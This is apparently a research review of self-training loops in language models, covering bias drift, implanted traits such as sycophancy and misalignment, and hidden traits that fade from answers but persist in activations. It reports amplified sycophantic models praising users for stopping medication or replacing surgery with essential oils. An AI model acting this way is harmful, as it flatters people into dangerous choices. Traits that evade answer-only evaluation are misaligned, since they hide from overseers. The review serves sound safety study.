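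The gender gap doesn't show a direction by itself, because squaring removes the sign. It rises if existing gaps widen, but also if the gaps for different professions scatter at random. In the seeded loop, 14 of the 28 gaps were wider in their original direction after five iterations, five were narrower, eight had changed sign, and one was still zero. Of the seven gaps that began above 10 points, three had widened and four had narrowed. Some individual gaps grew sharply. The model began by recognising women as nurses 9 points more often than men, and ended with a difference of 43 points. For attorneys, the gap in favour of men grew from 21 points to 49 with seeded text. With few-shot text, it reached 44 points at iteration 2 and then vanished.

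Restarted training produced weaker and less regular changes. With seeded text, the social-bias score jumped to 0.661 at iteration 1, then moved between 0.566 and 0.756, and ended at 0.656. The gender gap also jumped at once, to 17.5, and showed no clear trend afterwards. This looks more like a single shift than bias that accumulates. The steady rise appeared only when each generation started from the previous one's weights and the text was seeded.

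All four loops ended with a higher social-bias score than they started with. This is some evidence of a common direction, but the loops used different procedures, and Proskurina and colleagues report no repeat runs with different seeds. Their results also don't rule out contraction. Lexical diversity changed only modestly, but it can stay high while the model stops writing about, for example, men who are nurses.

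### Political lean that depends on the human text

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, varied which collection of human data they used. They ran 20 generations with five seeds. In each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of one of four small base models (1 to 2 billion parameters) on 4,000 texts from a growing pool, then added the model's output and new human text to the pool.

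The political experiment used tweets that US senators posted in 2021, divided into a left-wing and a right-wing group. Its five data sets took 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their tweets from the left-wing group. A larger language model scored the generated tweets from 0 for radical left to 100 for radical right, with 50 as neutral.

The direction of the shift depended on the political leaning of the human data. When the data leaned strongly to either side, the generated tweets became more moderate. When the data leaned moderately left, the tweets moved further left, and when it leaned moderately right, they crossed to the left of neutral. The shift was larger when the human data was more extreme.

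A single resting point slightly left of neutral would produce all three of the effects that Kovač and colleagues call reduction, amplification and reversal of bias. Suppose the models pull the average towards 45. A loop that starts at 20 moves towards the middle, one that starts at 48 moves away from it, and one that starts at 52 crosses it. A researcher who had tried only the data set at 48 would have reported that self-training amplifies left-wing bias, and would have had no sign that the movement would soon stop. A claim of unlimited drift therefore needs a comparison of several starting points. This experiment makes that comparison, and its results suggest a pull towards one point instead. The pull comes from the models, since the fresh human tweets draw the average back towards its starting value.

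Much of the movement probably comes from a narrowing of the range of views. The shares of extreme left and extreme right tweets both fell, the share of neutral ones rose, and the share of moderately partisan ones stayed about the same. If nearly all the human tweets come from one side, losing extreme tweets and gaining neutral ones moves the average towards the centre. But narrowing can't explain all of the movement, because the tilt to the left became stronger when Kovač and colleagues left out the neutral tweets. They suggest that there are two tendencies, one towards neutral text and a weaker one towards the left.

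Loops that used only one of the four base models gave similar results, though the tilt to the left was somewhat stronger for Falcon3-1B and weaker for Llama-3.2-1B. Kovač and colleagues describe the direction for each mix of tweets, but they do not say whether the direction was the same for all five seeds or estimate where the movement would end.

The human data also affected how much quality and variety a loop lost. Kovač and colleagues divided four collections of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs into 800 clusters and ran two loops on each. Clusters with a more varied vocabulary tended to deteriorate more, while those with higher-quality text tended to deteriorate less. In loops that mixed text from Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia, the properties of one source had little effect on what the model wrote in the style of another, and only three of the 21 statistically significant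 effects crossed between sources. A model's tweets could therefore shift while its encyclopedia entries hardly changed, and an average over all its writing would hide the difference.

Adding human text did not always reduce the loss of variety. On tweets, variety fell as the generated share of new text rose, but the loss levelled off once that share reached a half. On Wikipedia paragraphs, the loss was greatest at intermediate shares. Kovač and colleagues suspected that models learn more readily from text that matches their existing preferences, as generated text does. They tested this with a toy model that favours even numbers and learns from human data containing only odd ones. It reproduced the Wikipedia pattern because, at intermediate shares, the model learned little from the human examples and had fewer generated ones to learn from. The pattern disappeared when they removed the preference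 or included even numbers in the human data.

GPT-2 moved right when trained on news articles, while these four models tended to move left on senators' tweets, so self-training has no inherent political direction. Kovač and colleagues attribute such shifts to the interaction between a model and a particular data set, and warn against generalising from one data set.

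## Experiments that implant a trait and follow it

Roe and colleagues implant a trait before the loop begins and score it in every generation. This lets them choose how strong the trait is at the start, which researchers cannot do when they study a bias the model already has. Their study, published in May 2026, covers more traits and training methods than the experiments on political and gender bias and, unlike most of them, includes repeat runs. Its title describes iterative fine-tuning as "mostly idempotent", meaning that repeating it mostly changes nothing further.

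### Implanting and scoring a trait

The seven traits are sycophancy, misalignment, hopelessness, misanthropy, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), a mystical and effusive tone ("bliss"), and pessimism about NVIDIA's shares. To implant one, Roe and colleagues fine-tune a Qwen3 or Llama 3 model on a small set of model-written examples. In a sycophantic example, a user decides to replace all their books with rocks, and the answer calls this a genius move. The resulting seed model writes the training data for the next generation.

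The number of examples needed to implant a trait varies between traits and models. For each combination, Roe and colleagues searched for the smallest number that raised the trait's score past each of five thresholds (5, 20, 40, 60 and 80), so the loops began with weak, moderate and strong versions of the trait.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores answers to 12 questions where the model could show the trait but which don't hint at it, such as "I found twenty dollars on the sidewalk today." The final score is the average of the judge's possible scores, weighted by the probability it gives each one. If it gives 75 a probability of 40%, 80 a probability of 30% and 70 a probability of 20%, the final score is 75.6.

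A run counts as amplifying if any generation from the fourth onwards scores 15 points above the seed model, so longer runs have more chances to qualify. A run whose seed model scores above 85 cannot qualify, because the scale ends at 100.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, in this case the previous generation's answers to questions about personal dilemmas. Every generation restarted from the initial model, except in a few comparison runs. The traits mostly persisted or decayed. When each generation trained on 250 or 1,000 answers, the bliss score stayed roughly level. In another set of runs, it persisted for at least 20 generations without rising.

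Scores rose in a few isolated settings. Luckiness in a small Qwen3 model increased enough to count as amplification with 24 seed examples and 30 or 40 answers per generation, but with 26 seed examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth generation. The same model scored about 2 for hopelessness before seeding. That score rose to between 83 and 99 in some runs, but fell back to its starting level in runs with slightly different numbers of seed examples.

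To find out whether these rises would recur, Roe and colleagues repeated them with new random seeds. In one luckiness setting, none of ten repeats rose again, and in one sycophancy setting five of ten did. When they also retrained the seed model, none of the runs in either setting rose. The full set of repeats, ten for each setting, looks like this:

| Trait | Rose again with the same seed model | Rose again with a retrained seed model |
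|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued training | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Luckiness | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

Of the 43 rises with the same seed model, 36 were in hopelessness. The other traits rose again in 7 of 110 runs, even though Roe and colleagues repeated only settings where they had already seen a rise.

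The last column is weaker evidence against amplification than it looks. Roe and colleagues explain that a retrained seed model often failed to acquire the trait, which left nothing to amplify. The hopelessness score reached the 5-point threshold with 14 examples and the 40-point threshold with 16, and it passed 80 with 18. Because the score rises so steeply, a change of random seed could easily keep a model from acquiring the trait. These runs therefore show how hard it is to implant a trait with so few examples, but they provide little evidence about what happens to a trait once a model has it.

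The same steepness may explain why the rises were so erratic. If a model learns a trait either almost completely or hardly at all, a small chance difference between two batches of 30 answers can decide which way the next generation goes. Hopelessness runs tended to end either near the top of the scale or back at the bottom. That pattern is closer to the model of a behaviour that is present or absent, in which chance leads to takeover or extinction, than to a steady push. A steady push should also continue with larger samples, but bliss stopped rising when the samples grew. Larger samples also mean more training steps, however, so reduced sampling error may not be the only reason bliss stopped rising.

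### Training on documents

Roe and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment to imitate how generated text enters the data for pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training. The models continued neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition" into whole documents, rather than answering questions, and the next generation was trained on these documents. The researchers ran this version on four models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using three of the traits.

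The implanted trait amplified in 12 of 270 runs: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA pessimism and two for misalignment. In Qwen3-32B, bliss and misalignment rose only when each generation trained on 30 documents, and held steady or decayed with 50. These increases were somewhat more robust than those in supervised fine-tuning. When Roe and colleagues varied the batch size and learning rate of one misalignment or bliss case at a time, the trait decayed in most of the new runs but amplified again in several.

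Both methods restarted every generation from the initial model, so Roe and colleagues tested whether restarting had held the traits back. Carrying the weights forward was not enough to make a trait grow. Document training with continued weights produced no clear amplification in Qwen3-4B, and hopelessness under supervised fine-tuning behaved much the same with continued weights as with restarted ones.

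### Preference training

The exception was direct preference optimisation, the method that Ren and colleagues used in their experiment on answer length. Roe and colleagues gave it no judge or user to choose between answers. They simply declared the latest model's answers better, to imitate users who always prefer the newest version. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the initial model on 100 pairs of answers, with an example of the trait as the preferred answer and the initial model's own answer as the rejected one.
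2. Collect new pairs, 40 to 160 per generation, with the latest model's answer preferred and the initial model's answer rejected.
3. Train the latest model on those pairs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the updated model.

For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, training minimises

$$\log\left(1+e^{-\beta\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

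Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for departing from the reference.

At the start of each generation, the preferred answers are samples from the model that is about to be trained on them. Sumit and colleagues pointed out that training a model on exact samples of its own output changes nothing on average. The change therefore comes mainly from the rejected answers, because training makes the initial model's typical answers less likely. (Roe and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, so the preferred answers add some sharpening.) Unlike the effect of a filter, the effect of the rejected answers does not depend on variety among the latest model's outputs.

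With continued weights, the traits rose across a wide range of settings. The first round of training barely changed the scores, but in some runs they later reached the maximum. Bliss rose strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. Preference training reinforces whatever distinguishes the two sets of answers, and a mystical tone may distinguish them more clearly than the subtly bad financial advice in the misalignment examples. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Roe and colleagues also list sycophancy among the rising traits, but the paper describes preference training for only four traits, which do not include sycophancy.

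When every generation restarted from the initial model, the rise appeared only with a constant learning rate and a large set of pairs per generation, and even then it stopped after the second generation.

A simple calculation shows how restarting could make so much difference. Let $D_k$ be the trait's score in generation $k$ minus the initial model's score. Suppose that one generation of training moves the score by $c$ times the gap between the model that writes the preferred answers and the model that writes the rejected ones. Continued training adds this movement to the displacement already there, whereas restarted training begins again from zero. If the seed model is two points above the initial model, five more generations have these effects:

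| Weights | Source of rejected answers | Next displacement | Result if c = 0.5 | Result if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | Initial model | (1 + c)D_k | 15 points | 64 points |
| Continued | Model before the latest | D_k + c(D_k − D_{k−1}) | 3.9 points | 12 points |
| Restarted | Initial model | cD_k | 0.06 points | 2 points |

Roe and colleagues also tested the arrangement in the middle row, and luckiness still rose reliably, which fits a value of $c$ near 1 or above better than 0.5. The calculation is only a sketch, since the optimiser rescales its updates and the loss flattens once the model separates the two sets of answers well. But it shows how a difference too small for the judge to detect can grow when each generation builds on the last.

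Restarting the weights also changed the reference model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights. With continued weights, the reference was the previous generation's model, so the penalty limited how far the model moved in each generation but not how far it moved in total. The restarted runs used the initial model as the reference, so the penalty applied to the total distance from that model. Continuing the weights while keeping the initial model as the reference would show whether the weights or the reference matters.

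Of the language-model experiments described so far, continued preference training comes closest to the drift feared from self-training. The traits moved the same way across many settings, and the cause would keep acting as long as the two models' answers differed. However, the experiment cannot show whether the drift has a limit, because the judge's scale ends at 100 and Roe and colleagues report no measure that would show further movement. They also ran preference training on only one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

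### Rising scores and deteriorating text

In supervised fine-tuning and document training, the text usually deteriorated as the trait increased. One luckiness run ended with answers made almost entirely of clovers, sparkles and other emojis, which the judge scored near the maximum for luckiness. A Llama model with amplified hopelessness apologised in loops, while the small Qwen model often repeated the user's prompt word for word. The misaligned documents became short, repetitive insults.

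In these cases, the score rises partly because the outputs have narrowed onto a few phrases that happen to score highly for the trait. A model that answers every question with clovers scores at the top of the scale, but it no longer gives any advice, superstitious or otherwise. Roe and colleagues call collapse "a partial shield" against amplification, because a collapsed model is of little use to anyone.

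Sycophancy, described in an appendix, is an exception. The amplified models fell into a template of praise, but their answers stayed fluent. They told users that it was brave to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils, and never advised against either. A developer could not rely on incoherence to reveal this kind of narrowing.

Under continued preference training, by contrast, the branching factor, which estimates the number of plausible next tokens, rose along with the trait in the luckiness runs. It later fell sharply in three runs that combined many pairs per generation with a weak penalty, and these runs lost coherence. In the other runs, the judge's coherence scores mostly stayed high. Contraction cannot explain the rise in the trait, because the choice of tokens was widening at the time.

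The text still changed in ways that barely affected the coherence score. In the example Roe and colleagues examined most closely, the average sentence had become very short by the fourth generation. A typical bliss answer consisted of lines such as "You aren't the storm. You're the shore." Short sentences could themselves raise the branching factor, because the first word of a sentence is usually harder to predict than the words that follow, and shorter sentences mean more first words. The branching factor also does not measure the spread of the trait's scores, which Roe and colleagues do not report but which must shrink as the average approaches 100.

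### Limits of the test

Each trait was tested with twelve questions, so the score of any single run is noisy. Roe and colleagues set the threshold for amplification at 15 points, above that noise, and they write that with more computing power they would have used more questions, more answers to each and a stronger judge. If most of the noise comes from the tested model, as Kaplan found with his own instrument, the extra questions would help more than the stronger judge. A run that doesn't qualify as amplification may still include a real rise of several points. The large number of runs makes up for some of this noise, since a general tendency to rise should have produced amplification in more than 12 of the 270 document runs.

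Roe and colleagues trained on small data sets with no human text after the seed examples, most of which were extreme. On LessWrong, they explain that they chose these conditions because milder ones produced no amplification. They reason that if traits rarely grow under such favourable conditions, they are unlikely to grow under realistic ones.

That reasoning holds for human data, which would pull a trait back, but implanted traits differ from native ones in a way that could have the opposite effect. Restarting from the initial model removes an implanted trait, so each generation has to learn it again from the text, while a native trait remains because it is already in the initial weights. Sycophancy seems to be native. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it after each training stage in three families of open models and found that it arises mainly in pre-training and supervised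 fine-tuning, not in preference training. A developer who restarted every round of preference training from a supervised model would therefore start each round with a model that was already sycophantic. Restarting might still stop that sycophancy from growing, but Roe and colleagues did not test this.

Restarting also has a practical drawback. Roe and colleagues themselves call it a "likely unrealistic" defence, because a company that always returned to the same initial model could not build one improvement on another.

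Other kinds of continued training besides preference training can also move a trait steadily. In the loop that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied, where the teacher sees a cue that the student does not, the models began by refusing harmful requests, as their developers had trained them to. With some harmless cues they refused less and less often, and after enough rounds their text degenerated. This loop had no preferred and rejected answers, but as in continued preference training, each update built a difference between two sets of predictions into the weights.

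### A trait that fades from the answers but not from the weights

The closest follow-up to these experiments gives another reason for caution about traits that seem to decay. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls. They had each copy continue lists of random numbers and filtered out every output that contained a word. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers, used it to produce the next set, and repeated this for ten generations. The method relies on subliminal learning, in which a trait passes between related models through data that does not mention it.

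All three chains lost much, but not all, of the preference. When asked to choose an animal, the first models chose the owl every time. The next generation chose it in 56% of answers and the tenth in 21%, compared with none of 300 answers from the original model. Most of the drop happened in the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. No chain amplified the preference, which is consistent with Roe and colleagues' finding for restarted training.

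Vo and colleagues also measured how far each model's activations had moved from the original model's in the direction associated with the owl preference. In the tenth generation, this displacement was still about 58% of its size in the first model, although the owl's share of the answers had fallen to 21%. Without the standard system prompt, the general instruction that precedes a conversation, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but the displacement remained. When the researchers added a tenth-generation model's displacement to the original model's activations, the original model now named the owl in 19% of its answers without the system prompt.

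A judge that read only the answers given without the system prompt would have concluded that the preference was gone. Some of the traits that Roe and colleagues saw decay might also have survived in a form that their 12 questions did not bring out. However, their training text expressed the traits openly, and they took no internal measurements. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three chains because the filter let most of those models' outputs through, so their rates of decay may not be typical. Ten generations were too few to show whether the preference eventually disappears or settles at a low level. Vo and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with continued preference training to see whether a preference passed on in this way can grow instead of fading.

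## Loops with user feedback, and observations of deployed models

No user chose between answers in the preference-training loop of Roe and colleagues. Users of a real product affect the training data by picking the answers they prefer and deciding whether to keep using the model. They may also come back with opinions that earlier answers have shaped. Any of these effects could push a trait steadily in one direction.

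### When a model affects who supplies the data

A model that serves one group of users badly can drive some of them away. The next model then has fewer of the group's prompts to learn from and serves the group even worse. Researchers call such a loop "performative" because the model's behaviour changes the data that later models learn from. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) simulates this.

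Their main experiment starts with 5,000 excerpts from US news articles, 60% of them from right-leaning outlets. (The text gives the opposite split in one place, but the data table and the group shares both put the right in the majority.) Each model writes continuations of human excerpts, and the next model trains on them. To imitate left-leaning users giving up on the model, the researchers cut the left's share of the excerpts from 40% to 22% over three generations. A classifier then labels each model's continuations of 1,000 test articles, half from each side. For Llama 3.1 8B, the right-leaning share changed as follows:

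| Training text and weights | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text, continued training | 55.9% | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Human text, continued training | 55.9% | 57.3% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| Generated text, restarted training | 55.9% | 62.2% | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| Human text, restarted training | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.0% | 60.9% |

The left's share of the data fell in all four rows, so the human-text rows show how much this fall alone changed the model. Generated text added about 12 points to the rise in the score with continued training and four points with restarted training, where the score had levelled off by the third generation.

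The experiment does not contain the feedback it is meant to study. The left's share fell on a schedule fixed in advance, whatever the model wrote, so a more biased model did not drive away more users. Wang and colleagues explain that they had no access to data on how real users respond. Their results for Llama 2 7B also suggest that the falling share mattered little:

| Left's share of the excerpts | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
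|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 40% | 58.0% | 64.5% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Stays at 40%, new excerpts | 58.0% | 65.1% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Stays at 40%, same excerpts reused | 58.0% | 65.0% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Falls from 20% | 64.2% | 67.7% | 65.5% | 69.3% |
| Stays at 20%, new excerpts | 64.2% | 67.4% | 68.2% | 67.8% |

The bias grew as much when the left's share stayed at 40% as when it fell. Wang and colleagues report that performative feedback makes bias grow faster, but their ordinary loop also reused the same excerpts in every generation, which could explain why bias grew more slowly there.

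The table also compares two starting points. The models that began further to the right moved less and ended up less right-leaning than the others. Wang and colleagues suggest that an already biased model has little left to reinforce, but that doesn't explain why these models stopped below 70% when the others passed it. The result counts against the idea that bias grows faster the larger it is, although the starting data differed and the tables give only one value per setting, with no spread across seeds.

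In the GPT-2 study, the researchers sampled the training text at a temperature of 1 without truncation, so the sampling settings do not explain the rise. Sharpening could still have come from the five passes each model made over its training text. Sumit and colleagues found that even two passes made a model's outputs much less varied. The test continuations were also generated deterministically, so a small change in probabilities could turn many of them from left to right. The experiment did not measure spread, so it cannot show how much of the rise is narrowing onto the majority.

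A second task measured whether models prefer factual answers to creative ones as the share of creative writing in the data fell from 20% to zero. The preference for factual answers grew, but all the raw scores lay between 0.4 and 0.6, a range the researchers stretched to fill their graphs. In a third task, the gap between a model's accuracy on easy and hard mathematics problems shrank, partly because its overall accuracy fell.

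Keeping all the old data slowed the growth of political bias in some loops, but it did not bring the score back towards 50% as it had in the GPT-2 study. Wang and colleagues propose generating at least four candidates per prompt, keeping those that score best for fluency and similarity to the human continuation, and taking more examples from the shrinking group. This method gave the lowest political bias of the five they compared, but keeping all the data worked better on the creative-writing task. The similarity score requires the original human text, so the method is partly another way of using human data to limit drift.

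### When several models train on one another's outputs

Wang and colleagues also ran loops in which a second, unchanging model wrote some of the training text. When it wrote half of the text, the right-leaning share for Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 61.6% to 71.8% over three generations of continued training. When Qwen wrote only a fifth of the text, the share rose from 60.5% to 69.9% in one generation and then fell to 67.4%. This would be expected if the outside model pulled Qwen towards its own average, much as a fixed supply of human text would.

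Ferbach and colleagues proved that selection by a fixed preference moves a single model towards what people like best. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang and colleagues study a more complicated case, in which two models keep learning from each other's outputs and their users may want different things. In every round, each model trains on a mixture of real data, unselected generated data and generated data that people have chosen.

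They prove that if real data make up a large enough share of both mixtures, the two models settle at a single stable point wherever they start. Their distance from it shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round. The required share of real data depends on how strongly each model responds to changes in its data. When both mixtures meet it, the stable point differs from the result of training only on real data by an amount at most proportional to the share of generated data. Under these conditions, neither selection nor exchange between models causes unlimited drift. The proof assumes loss functions with a single minimum, which large neural networks do not have.

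At the stable point, more curation can leave a model less aligned with its own users. Suppose that curation makes a model's answers one point clearer but half a point less accurate, and that users value both equally. Before the other model reacts, users gain half a point. Now suppose that the other model learns from these answers and passes back 80% of any change in accuracy, but none of the change in clarity. The loss of accuracy builds up to

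$$\frac{0.5}{1-0.8} = 2.5$$

points, and users end up 1.5 points worse off. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with two-dimensional models. With their numbers, however, the models would never settle, because each full exchange between them multiplies deviations in one direction by about −1.6.

Zhang and colleagues ran experiments with two image generators. The users of one model preferred warm colours and those of the other preferred cool ones. Raising the curated share of the warm model's training data from 50% to 60% made its images warmer when at most 30% of its generated data came from the other model, but less warm in a setting with a larger share from the other model. After 54 rounds, the weights of both models had almost stopped changing. Some images had become nearly a single colour, so strong selection had also narrowed the outputs.

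A test with two small language models shows how such movement can go unnoticed when models are evaluated only on their original tasks. One model summarised long articles and the other paraphrased short texts, and each was trained only on text supplied by the other. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but both improved on the other's kind of text.

### How far ordinary post-training moves a model's opinions

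Continued preference training produced the steadiest amplification in the experiments of Roe and colleagues. Whether this happens in practice depends partly on how much ordinary preference training changes a model's opinions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured this by following models through post-training, the stages that teach a pre-trained model to follow instructions and give the answers people prefer. Each model goes through the stages once, and no later model learns from its outputs, so this is not a self-training loop.

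The researchers tested four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at many points during training, using 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning, and its direction depended on the data. Llama 3 3B became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration when trained on WildChat, which contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and this shift had essentially peaked after 9% of the training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of model-written instructions and answers, neutral answers rose by one point and supportive ones by 15. These shifts matched the leanings of the data, as 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues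 think WildChat is neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to avoid taking sides. If so, a single round of fine-tuning passed a habit from one company's model to another's, though nobody chose the data for that purpose.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on standard data sets then changes opinions very little, but their figures for one of those data sets are less clear-cut. For climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by one point with DPO, 20 points with PPO, which uses a separate reward model, and 27 points with SimPO, a relative of DPO. In all nine combinations of method and topic in their table, support rose and neutrality fell.

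The preferred and rejected answers in these data sets usually take similar positions and differ mainly in style. To test whether this limits the change, the researchers had a larger model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points, SimPO raised it by 15 and PPO left it unchanged. When they instead marked the opposing answers as preferred, which the model had rarely given before, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition.

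The contrast between preferred and rejected answers may also explain why preference training amplified traits in one self-training loop but not in another. Roe and colleagues always preferred answers from a model with the trait to answers from a model without it. Wang and colleagues also tried DPO in their news loop, but chose the preferred answers only for fluency. With continued training, the right-leaning share fell from 63.1% to 61.3% over three generations, while fluency improved.

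### Beliefs that pass between users and models

Using a model may also change people's opinions, which they then pass on to its successor. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) call one possible result lock-in, in which a population settles on a false belief and stops responding to evidence. They study it with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

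In the mathematical model, $N-1$ users estimate an unknown number from their own noisy observations and from the advice of one AI system. The system learns from all the users' current beliefs and gives each a weight $\lambda_1$. Each user gives the system's advice a weight $\lambda_2$ and treats it as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what that user told the system earlier. One trip from the users to the system and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by

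$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this product is greater than 1, echoes of the earliest observations grow exponentially. New observations arrive at a constant rate and soon have almost no influence, so everyone becomes certain of a wrong value. With 100 users, this happens if both weights exceed 0.1. If the product is 1 or less, beliefs converge on the truth.

In this model, lock-in resembles the outcome of the bell-curve loop. Uncertainty vanishes and the estimate settles on a wrong value. Chance determines whether that value is too high or too low, because early errors are equally likely in either direction.

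For the simulation, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 Nano play 100 people and an authority that summarised their opinions. The people revised their views after hearing the summary. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9, so they shifted as well as narrowed. But the same model played every part, so its biases may have determined the direction. The simulation also didn't involve self-training, because the model's weights never changed.

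The real conversations came from WildChat, which covers 167,062 users over a year. Qiu and colleagues arranged the concepts in the conversations into a tree of related ideas. They measured diversity mainly by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be in that tree, and applied this measure to what users wrote about morality, politics and religion.

Over the year, diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues looked for changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version of a model. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test, but at one switch the other measures gave mixed results. They then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for user identity. All six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two of the effects were statistically significant,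 and the effect on the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

This is weak evidence that what users write is narrowing, and it does not show in which direction, because Qiu and colleagues did not measure which opinions became more common. The drops may also have nothing to do with feedback, since people may use a new version for different tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know why the drops occurred.

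### AI-generated text on the web

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled new English-language web pages monthly from August 2022 to May 2025. By May 2025, a detector classified about 35% of the new pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted. Liu and Han cite a much higher figure, 74.2%, from an industry crawl, but it counts pages with any AI text, whereas the 35% is based on each page's longest paragraph.

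Pages in the AI group were more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.070 compared with 0.053 for the others. In months with more AI text, the whole sample was also more uniform in meaning. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant loss of variety in writing style, but months with more AI text had more pages with a positive tone. The average positivity score was 0.70 for the AI group and 0.34 for the rest.

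These correlations come from 33 months in which the share of AI text was mostly rising, so anything else that rose over the same period would correlate with it. Even if AI text caused the change in tone, the models themselves may not have drifted. If AI text grows from nothing to 35% of new pages, and AI and non-AI pages each keep their average tone, the overall score rises from 0.34 to about 0.47. It would reach 0.70 if all new pages were AI text. The score could go higher only if later models were more positive than earlier ones, and the study does not compare them.

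Other measures of diversity can give different results. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) reports that AI-written news articles were less similar to human-written ones than might be expected, which increased diversity. The AI articles' similarity scores also varied less, for all three model families tested. Adding AI articles can therefore make a collection of news more varied even though the AI articles themselves have a narrower range.

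How much of this text reaches later models depends on which pages developers collect. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), about four-fifths of the growth in pages with AI text came from poorly connected sites, while the best-connected sites had the least. A developer who favours well-connected sites would collect a smaller share of AI text than the overall figures suggest.

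### Why successive releases cannot settle the question

If the same test shows that sycophancy, for example, has grown across a company's released models, it is hard to attribute the growth to self-training, because a company usually changes its data, training methods and aims between releases. In *Value Drifts*, a different fine-tuning set moved the same model's neutrality on immigration by tens of points. A change in fine-tuning data could therefore explain an increase of that size between two releases without any self-training.

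Flat scores across releases would be just as hard to interpret. Developers test for traits such as sycophancy and train against them, so the feedback loop could push every release toward these traits without the scores showing it. A series of releases is also a single run that nobody can repeat with new random seeds.

Few releases resemble the loops in the experiments, because developers rarely train a model mainly on its predecessor's raw output. Even a training set made only of web pages that were new in mid-2025 would be about two-thirds human-written, and models from several companies would have contributed to the rest. Dolezal and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the degradation seen when a model is trained on its own text also occurs among many different models. Developers who deliberately train on a model's own outputs usually filter them first, and the filter may affect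 the resulting model's behaviour more than anything in the text does.

A developer could get better evidence by training a control model on human text instead of the predecessor's output. Qiu and colleagues suggest studying the influence of users through randomised experiments, which companies with their own chatbots could run on a large scale. Outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some users.
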